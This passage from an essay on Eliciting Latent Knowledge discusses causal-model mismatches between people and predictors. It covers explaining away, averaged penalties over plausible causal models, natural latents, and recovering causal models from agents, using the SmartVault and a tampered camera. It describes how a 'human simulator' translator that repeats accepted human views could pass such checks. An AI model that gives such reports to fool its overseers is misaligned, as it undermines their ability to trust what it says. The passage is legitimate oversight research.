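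Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be less tidy than this. They think an AI is unlikely to use a different fundamental physics from ours, but it might predict society from principles that don't refer to individual people. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of a model's computations are neither more nor less detailed than human concepts and may have no short explanation.

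### Several causes of one effect

People and models can also use the same variables and draw different conclusions from them. Suppose an alarm has two independent causes, each present half the time, and either one always sets it off. If the alarm rings, the probability of the first cause rises from 1/2 to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If we then learn that the second cause is present, the probability of the first falls back to 1/2, because the second is enough to explain the alarm. This pattern is called *explaining away*.

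In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave people and four language models problems with this structure and asked how likely one variable was, given the others. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern and showed explaining away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. Both people and models, Claude least of all, tended to treat the two causes as related, even though the problems implied that they were independent.

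These models are now old, and the study compared their answers rather than their internal states, but it is relevant to any check that uses people as judges. The SmartVault has the same structure, because either a real diamond or a tampered camera can make a diamond appear on the video. Judges who explain away less than they should will mark down a translator whose probabilities are correct.

### Averaging over the causes people find plausible

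In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski acknowledges that a check based on matching causes will fail if the predictor has better causal models than people do. Demski's remedy is to take people's uncertainty into account. Instead of comparing the translator with one causal model, we compare it with every model that people find plausible and average the penalties:

Penalty(*T*) = Σ_m P(*m*) × *D*(*T*, *m*)

Here P(*m*) is the probability that people assign to causal model *m*, and *D*(*T*, *m*) measures how much the translator's answers after an intervention differ from what *m* predicts. Demski expects this to be quite informative, because a translator whose answers fit only improbable causal models is probably a bad one.

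That is reasonable when people are roughly right, but not when the predictor has discovered something new. For many years, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, before researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. Imagine a predictor that had worked this out first, and judges who gave infection a probability of 5%. We ask what would happen if a patient took antibiotics:

| Translator's answer | Penalty if stress is the cause (95%) | Penalty if infection is the cause (5%) | Average |
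|---|---|---|---|
| The ulcer would heal | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The ulcer would stay | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

With only the doctors' favourite model, the penalties would have been 1 and 0. Averaging narrows the gap slightly, but the translator that reports the discovery still gets 19 times the penalty of the one that repeats the accepted view. With two possible causes, the right answer gets the lower average penalty only if people already think it more likely than not. If the true cause isn't on their list, the right answer gets no credit.

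A more lenient rule would accept any translator whose answers fit at least one plausible causal model. Both the translator that reports the discovery and the human simulator would pass, so the rule wouldn't help us choose between them.

Averaging is more useful for deciding which questions to ask. If removing the diamond makes the pedestal lighter in every plausible causal model, a translator that gives a different answer is probably wrong. If the models differ on how a robber could have got in, the translator's answer shouldn't count for much. Applying the penalty only to questions where the models give the same answer would avoid penalizing the predictor unfairly in some cases, though people can also be unanimously wrong, as they are about object A.

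### Variables that any good model must share

Another approach is to look for concepts that every good predictor has to represent in some form. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) prove that such concepts exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents that give the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain it with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be a function of the other's.

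Split the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. In its simplest exact form, the result has two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the predictor's hidden variables, Λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the human concept, *H*, from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

*H* must then be a function of Λ. When Λ is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so the value of *H* computed from *X*₁ is independent of the value computed from *X*₂. These values are always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if they never vary, so *H* is constant once Λ is fixed. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*, and if each agent has one for the same observations, each can translate the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if the conditions hold approximately, the translation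 holds approximately.

If a coin has an unknown bias, we can estimate it closely from the first thousand tosses or from the next thousand. Once we know the bias, the first thousand tosses give us no more information about the second thousand. Any model whose variables make the two sets of tosses independent in this way must therefore contain the bias in some form.

Gliders probably qualify too. Suppose the observations are detailed enough to identify a glider from either a few early frames or a few later ones. Given the complete state of the cells in between, the early and late frames are independent, because that state determines everything that follows. The theorem then guarantees that the presence of the glider is a function of the cells. It doesn't guarantee this for "Active", a label people use for anything they can't identify.

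The theorem is reassuring about whether a translation exists, but we can't use it to find one or to predict how complicated it will be. Its conditions also exclude many of the cases that matter most for the SmartVault. If a robber has tampered with the camera perfectly, neither half of the video shows whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails. When redundancy holds, someone who reasoned well enough could work out the answer from the observations alone. The theorem is therefore most useful when the observations determine the answer but are too numerous or too complicated for people to analyse.

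The requirement that both agents agree about the observations is also demanding, because we want to question a powerful predictor for the very reason that it predicts better than we do. The theorem could still apply to a narrower set of observations that people and the predictor forecast equally well.

### Learning the model's causes first

Researchers can also reverse the order by first finding out which variables the predictor uses, then testing them on the predictor, and only then connecting them to human concepts. Kantamneni and Tegmark did roughly this when they looked for repeating patterns in the activations before proposing how the models add. With this approach, disagreement with people no longer counts against a translator, because researchers judge the proposed variables by the predictor's behaviour.

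Causal structure may also be recoverable from what an agent does. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's decisions, and *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) proposes to work out the conditions under which algorithms can do the same. However, the proof starts with a fixed list of variables and recovers only how they affect one another. This method would help if a model and a person agreed on the variables and disagreed about the causes, as in the ulcer example, but it wouldn't reveal that a model that seemed to reason about gliders was really using cells.

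People would then have to learn what the researchers had found. This was easy for Othello, where it meant replacing "black" with "mine" on alternate turns. The rules for cells are also short, and anybody who knows them can see why object A comes back. But a square with a thousand cells on each side contains a million cells, too many for a person to follow. People would need new intermediate concepts, such as "a square of four cells repairs itself if one dies", and they could check each one by running the simulation.
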